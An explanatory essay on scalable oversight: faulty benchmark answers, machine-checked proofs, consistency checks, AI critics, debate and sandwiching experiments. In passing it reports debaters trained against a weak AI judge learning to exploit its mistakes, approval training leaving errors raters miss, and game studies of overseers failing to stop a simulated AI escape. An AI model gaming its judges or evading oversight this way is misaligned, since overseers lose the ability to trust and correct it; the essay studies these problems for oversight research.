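GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find online. Experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, according to Labindex, a website that tracks AI tests. The best-known part of GPQA, GPQA Diamond, includes only questions that two experts who had not written them both answered correctly. By September 2026 the top model had reached 95.45% on Diamond, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, had stopped testing new models on it. The research group Epoch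 AI estimates that 5–10% of the Diamond questions are invalid, according to Labindex. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

Identifying those answers is hard. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of how ability relates to success on each question to look for questions on which stronger LLMs tended to choose the same "wrong" option. It flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Either the reference answers are wrong, or the stronger LLMs chose wrong options that the question writers had designed to look plausible to non-experts. The audit treated the reference answers as correct because non-experts couldn't reliably determine which explanation was right.

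*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has more known problems. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of checks and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

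Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps most questions with wrong reference answers, and these make up a larger share of the remaining set as models improve. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and models solve 80% of the sound questions but match a wrong answer only 2% of the time. Of every 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and 49 faulty ones pass the filter, so about 20% of the remaining questions are faulty. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty.

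Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had experts recheck the whole exam. The experts confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. On questions where the experts had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and other models gained 30 to 40 points. Across all the questions, the models gained roughly 8 to 12 points. The corrections may favour models somewhat, because the experts could see where repeated answers from several models differed from the reference answer. Clearer wording also makes some questions easier. But the gains are large enough to show that many of the models' apparent failures were caused by faults in the test. The exam was published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (January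 2026).

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and many of those were faulty too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people reviewed the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so a reviewer has little chance of catching a subtle mistake by reading it through. But people could evidently recognise many of these mistakes once they were pointed out, so ordinary review had missed errors that the mathematicians were capable of understanding.

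### Possible warning signs

Experts can become less reliable while agreeing with each other almost as often, so developers who don't already have the right answers can't count on falling agreement to reveal the problem. In the worked example, suppose that two experts judge each answer and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 84% of the old model's answers and 83% of the answers from the new model that often misleads them, even though their false-acceptance rate has more than tripled.

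This happens because two people agree least about wrong answers when each accepts half of them. If both accept 20%, they agree on 68% of the wrong answers. At 50% they agree on half, and at 90% they agree on 82%, mostly by making the same mistake. Agreement can therefore fall as experts lose their ability to catch errors, then rise again after they have lost it. Agreement is even less informative when both experts accept the same wrong answers. They then agree on 92% of the misleading model's answers, more than the 90% that independent experts reach on the nearly error-free one. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether agreement falls as models overtake the experts who judge them. Phan and colleagues measured disagreement at one point in time, to find faulty questions.

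Longer checking times are another possible sign, since an expert who struggles to follow an answer might slow down. However, the student programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent hardly any longer checking the model's programs after its training, even though they missed many more errors. Specialists may behave differently, but a convincing error gives them no reason to slow down, and raters who are paid per answer or have a time limit can't slow down much.

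Experts might also reverse more of their verdicts when they look again. People who write tests often do this. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians wrote questions for AI models, and many revised a question, or sometimes its answer, after reading the models' replies. Some found mistakes by writing out their own solutions. Reversals like these show that the first verdict was unreliable, but a low reversal rate doesn't show that first verdicts were reliable, because an expert who misses an error once may miss it again. An expert may also change a correct verdict because the model argued well. To distinguish corrections from mistaken reversals, researchers could randomly assign experts to look again with or without the model's argument, using answers known to be right or wrong. Nobody appears to have run that experiment with successive models.

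The sign that researchers have tested most is strong models independently choosing the same option when it differs from the reference answer, which suggests that the reference answer should be rechecked. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to direct experts to suspicious questions, and found faults in two sets of school-level mathematics questions that another team had already cleaned up. In some, the reference answer treated a percentage change as a fixed amount. Something that loses 10% of its value each year falls from $100 to $81 in two years, but treating the loss as a fixed $10 a year gives $80.

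*From Small to Large* (2026) applied a similar test to medical exam questions. On 94 questions, none of twelve models gave the published answer, and at least eight agreed on the same alternative. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, found fault with the question or its published answer in 59 of these, and a second reviewer told to defend the published answer could not. In the other 35, the models may have shared a mistake. Because the auditor was also an AI, any error it shared with the tested models would have been counted as an error by the experts. Agreement among models is useful for deciding which questions people should review, but it doesn't show whether the models or the experts are right.

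### Different limits for different tasks

Within a profession, experts lose the ability to judge a model's answers on some tasks before others. A doctor may see in seconds that a drug dose is ten times too high but need hours to decide whether a long treatment plan leaves something out.

TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* describes a 2026 study of 21 models on 29 published cases. When the models had all the test results, the best named the right final diagnosis about nine times in ten. But more than 80% of the time, the models failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses at the start, when they had much less information about the patient. AI-Rx takes this as a reason to doubt the physicians' panel that preferred GPT-5.5. The study scored models, not doctors, so it can't show that doctors would have made better lists. It does show that a model's success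 at one part of a diagnosis doesn't reliably predict its success at another, and the same may be true of the doctors who check it.

In some tasks, an independent outcome can show when a model has overtaken the experts. For example, a pathologist can examine an ovarian tumour after surgery, whatever anyone saw on the ultrasound scan. In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, AI models found 89.3% of cancers and expert examiners found 82.4%, at the same rate of false alarms. The AI's lead over non-experts was about twice as large. If hospitals could check the AI only against an average expert's reading, at least seven of its correct detections in every hundred cancers would have looked like false alarms.

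A panel's agreement can't replace an independently confirmed outcome. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises the study for defining the correct reading of an X-ray as the majority view of the radiologists and the AI under test. Without surgery, pathology or long-term follow-up, nobody could tell whether the AI or the radiologists were right when they disagreed.

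A single figure for how often experts miss errors can therefore be misleading. Suppose a medical model's wrong answers are split evenly between drug doses and long treatment plans, and doctors accept 10% of the wrong doses and 80% of the wrong plans. The average false-acceptance rate is 45%, so a developer who relied on it would trust the doctors too little on doses and far too much on treatment plans.

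## Ways to check answers that no expert can judge

When experts can no longer tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, asking more experts doesn't help. Other ways to check the answers either add a different kind of evidence to the experts' judgment or don't rely on it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A claim and its proof, both in a formal language | Acceptance or rejection |
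| Delayed outcomes | Many forecasts or recommendations, and what happened later | An average score |
| Seeded errors | Answers with planted mistakes | An estimate of the real errors that reviewers missed |
| Two independent checkers | Two separate lists of errors in the same work | An estimate of the errors that neither found |
| Consistency checks | Several related questions | Contradictions, each of which proves an error |
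| AI critics and debate | An answer and another model's objections to it | A better-informed verdict |

### A proof too long for anyone to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and came with no paper for people to read. Written out, it would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A day later, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

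A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each one applies a fixed logical rule. A short program called the kernel then checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so a fluent error is no more likely to pass than a clumsy one.

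According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the certification covered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release: whether the formal statement matches the conjecture, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a different one, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

Only people could answer the first question. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib. Experts therefore had to judge a short statement instead of 17 million lines.

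Computers did most of the remaining checking. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on axioms, an author could add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. A separate tool, described in Lean's package index, Reservoir, takes a trusted file with the statement, an untrusted file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms. It confirmed that the statement in the proof file was identical to the trusted one.

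Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checkers therefore ran several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the kernels also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

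A correct proof is still useless if the formal statement doesn't express what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced on a Lean forum a complete formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub (a placeholder).

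On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians could thus trust Alpöge's proof sooner than Masullo's, even though Alpöge's was much longer and Masullo's was the one people could read.

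The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one doesn't. Their objection is about the proof's value to mathematicians and gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The larger limitation of proofs is that most professional questions have no formal version. Nobody can derive from axioms that a particular patient needs surgery, because that would require an exact and complete description of the patient's body. Even in software, a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down.

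### Waiting for the outcome

Even when nobody can prove an answer, people can sometimes check it against what happens later. For example, when a model forecasts an election or predicts how a new alloy will behave, the vote or an experiment later shows how accurate the prediction was. Reading the result usually takes far less expertise than judging the model's reasoning.

One outcome is weak evidence about one answer, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, often with the Brier score:

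score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a model that always forecasts 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident model that always forecasts 90% scores 0.25. Luck affects every question, so it takes about 80 independent questions for this 0.04 gap to reach twice its standard error.

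Those questions also have to resolve. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that a recent model's forecasts can't be scored until the dates they refer to. A question about 2035 can't help anyone decide whether to trust a model in 2026. Questions that resolve within weeks can be scored sooner, but a model that does well on them may do badly on distant ones.

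Confounding is another difficulty, because something other than the advice may explain the outcome. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that does nothing. With or without it, 90% of fit patients and 50% of frail patients recover. Doctors follow the recommendation for 80 of 100 fit patients and 20 of 100 frail ones. Recovery is then 82% among treated patients and 58% among the rest, so the worthless advice appears to raise recovery by 24 percentage points. Assigning patients at random, as in the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, removes this problem but requires many patients and can take years.

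Some outcomes can never be observed. If a judge follows an AI's advice and keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed another crime if released. Researchers can then find people the model wrongly classified as safe, but not those it wrongly classified as dangerous. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will have a stroke and the doctor prevents it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

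### Estimating how many errors reviewers missed

Seeded errors and paired checkers can show how far to trust a review without waiting for an outcome. Suppose researchers plant 40 errors in a set of AI-written reports, and experts catch 26 of them, or 65%. The experts also find 13 errors that the AI made by itself. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, the number of natural errors is

13 / 0.65 = 20

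and seven of these are still in the reports. Forty planted errors give only a rough catch rate, though. The 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 40 runs from about 50% to 78%, which puts the number of natural errors between roughly 17 and 26, before allowing for luck in how many natural errors the experts found.

The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as natural ones. If the experts caught only 40% of the natural errors, the reports contained about 33 of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared bugs that contractors had planted in code written by ChatGPT with bugs that raters had noticed during their ordinary work. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, and being harder to catch would make an estimate like this one too high. But the comparison included only natural bugs that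 somebody had already noticed, so it left out the hardest ones.

Planted errors become less representative of the errors models actually make as models surpass the experts. Researchers can plant only mistakes they understand, while a very capable model may make mistakes that no expert would recognise. Training on human approval increases this difference because it tends to leave the errors that raters miss.

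With two checkers, nobody has to plant anything. Suppose two experts separately review the same reports. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second expert found 6 of the first expert's 12, or half. If that is also the share of all errors that the second expert catches, then the second expert's 10 are half of the total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

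If the reports also contain ten errors so convincing that neither expert can see them, the two lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but there are really 30 errors, of which 14 remain. The calculation assumes that an error the first expert misses is no harder than average for the second to find. When the same errors fool both experts, their lists overlap more than the calculation assumes, and dividing by that overlap gives too low an estimate. When two specialists look for different things, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. An overlap of only 3 would give an estimate of 40. Fluent errors are likely to mislead both experts, so it is safer to read the estimate as a minimum.

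### Catching a model in a contradiction

A person can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. For example, if a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but less than a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues generalized this test. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers, and check whether the model's answers are related in the same way.

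Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and these changes to the board shifted its rating by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Even a beginner can see that the two estimates can't both be right.

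Rare contradictions are hard to find. A search that evolved awkward chess positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. Giving the chess engine Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

Even when no expert can judge a model's answers, researchers can check whether they contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 how likely an event was to happen and, separately, how likely it was not to happen. In 10.9% of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, compared with 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 failed 58.8% of the time on a harder test, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. In a test of bail decisions covering 1,560 suspects, there were 78 whom GPT-3.5 refused bail but then granted it when the researchers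 made their criminal records worse.

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a model can pass every check and still be wrong, for example by consistently applying an outdated medical rule. Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass known checks might therefore make its errors harder to find without making it more accurate.

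People can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for these mistakes in a theory of how a person can question a model over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim survives at most 40% of the time after one round and about 1% after five independent rounds. But if every round tests for the same weakness, a false claim that passes the first may pass them all.

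### Critics that point out errors

An expert who can't find an error may still recognise it once someone points it out. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to read a question and an answer and point out faults in the answer. To train it, contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and then rated different critiques of that code. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention.

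One example uses the folder task from the Codex experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which a program may open files only from one permitted folder. ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's location began with the folder's name, "/safedir". CriticGPT identified the flaw that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. A programmer who missed this flaw can confirm it in seconds after reading the critique.

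CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Raters also preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they often wrote short reviews, and some didn't know the code libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely outperform the models.

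OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of cases they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged, and its comments may have led some reviewers to mark down sound answers.

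The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. When contractors started from its comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and had fewer false alarms.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on coding and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the weaker model judged better with a critic than with the proposer alone. The rate at which it accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the rate at which it rejected correct ones hardly rose. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique rather than from further rounds of argument.

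In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the same may well apply to people. A critic can help an expert by naming an input that makes a program fail, because the expert can run the program to check, but merely calling an argument unconvincing gives the expert another opinion to weigh.

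### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models. They hoped each side would expose the other's false claims, leaving the judge with a few points simple enough to decide.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people who were not experts in the subject. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three short turns each. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

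Debate helped, but these judges were still unreliable, since guessing would have given 50%. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single model. Comparisons like these may overstate the advantage of debate, as Elasky and colleagues point out, because a model that must defend a false answer is a worse adviser than one that is free to choose its answer.

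In other experiments, some of the benefit came from access to evidence. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see, and the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. This matters for experts, who often have all the relevant documents but can't evaluate them.

Developers would also need to judge far more debates than people have time for, but AI judges have been less promising than human ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which training with a weaker AI judge improved models' mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

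### When the helper makes the same mistake

An AI helper may make the same errors as the model it is checking, especially if the two learned from the same data. CriticGPT started from the same base model as the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI compared it with. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters in their experiment.

Suppose experts working alone accept 60 out of 100 wrong answers, a critic misses the errors in 30 of them, and experts reject every answer in which the critic finds a real error. If the experts' mistakes and the critic's are independent, 18 wrong answers get through (60 × 0.30). If all 30 answers that the critic misses are also among the experts' 60, then 30 get through, as many as the critic would have missed without any experts.

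Debate rules can require one model to attack an answer that both would otherwise accept. The judge then hears an objection even when both models make the same mistake, but also hears one whenever the answer is correct. The requirement doesn't help if the judge can't tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive.

Planted errors are a poor test for shared mistakes because the helper didn't make them. For the same reason, they make the traffic-light ratings shown to doctors look better than they are. A better test would use natural errors on questions with known answers, and compare how often a critic catches its own model's errors with how often it catches those of unrelated models. Lean's kernel can't have picked up Claude's mistakes, because it applies fixed rules and learns nothing from text.

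### Rehearsing while experts still know the answer

Researchers can't measure whether any of these methods lead people to the truth when nobody knows the answer. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests the methods on questions that experts can answer. It requires a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but is less reliable than experts. Non-experts use the method being tested to try to get correct answers from the model, and experts only score the results at the end. The non-experts stand in for future experts working with a model that has surpassed them.

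Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
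| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, which is encouraging. But each row for non-experts comes from only four people per task, after the researchers dropped the strongest participant in each group for outperforming the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Overseers of a superhuman model could not learn this way. Even with this feedback, some participants accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. When their combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

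*Confirmation bias* (2025) followed up this work with more committed participants and unrestricted web searches, but structured help for the human judges gave no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The model was already highly accurate, so people had less to add. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to a more open-ended task. Users without enough software expertise guide a model's work on a document, and an expert judges how well the result matches what the users wanted.

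A method that works across a small gap in ability may fail across a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this happens by having AI models play games in which one tries to catch or resist another. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess. If a player is rated E₁ at a game and the opponent E₂, the player's expected chance of winning is

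1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers estimated how the two are related separately for each game.

They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. Developers could cover this gap in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to work, so three stages that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for finding the liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting malicious code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. The estimates were even lower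 for stronger systems.

These percentages apply to particular games between AI models and don't predict how often human experts would fail. The general ratings came from public votes on chatbot answers, which may partly reward style, and much of the malicious code would have been obvious to a person. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, but being more capable helped debaters little, so the design of a check can matter as much as the size of the capability gap.

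The 2026 experiments also suggest that the size of the gap in ability between the judge and the critic or debater doesn't alone determine whether the method helps. Critics helped only where they were clearly better than the judge, so some gap is useful, as long as the judge can verify what the critic points out. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the gap between debater and judge was largest for the human participants and the small open models, yet debate improved the people's accuracy and brought the small models no comparable gain in most settings.
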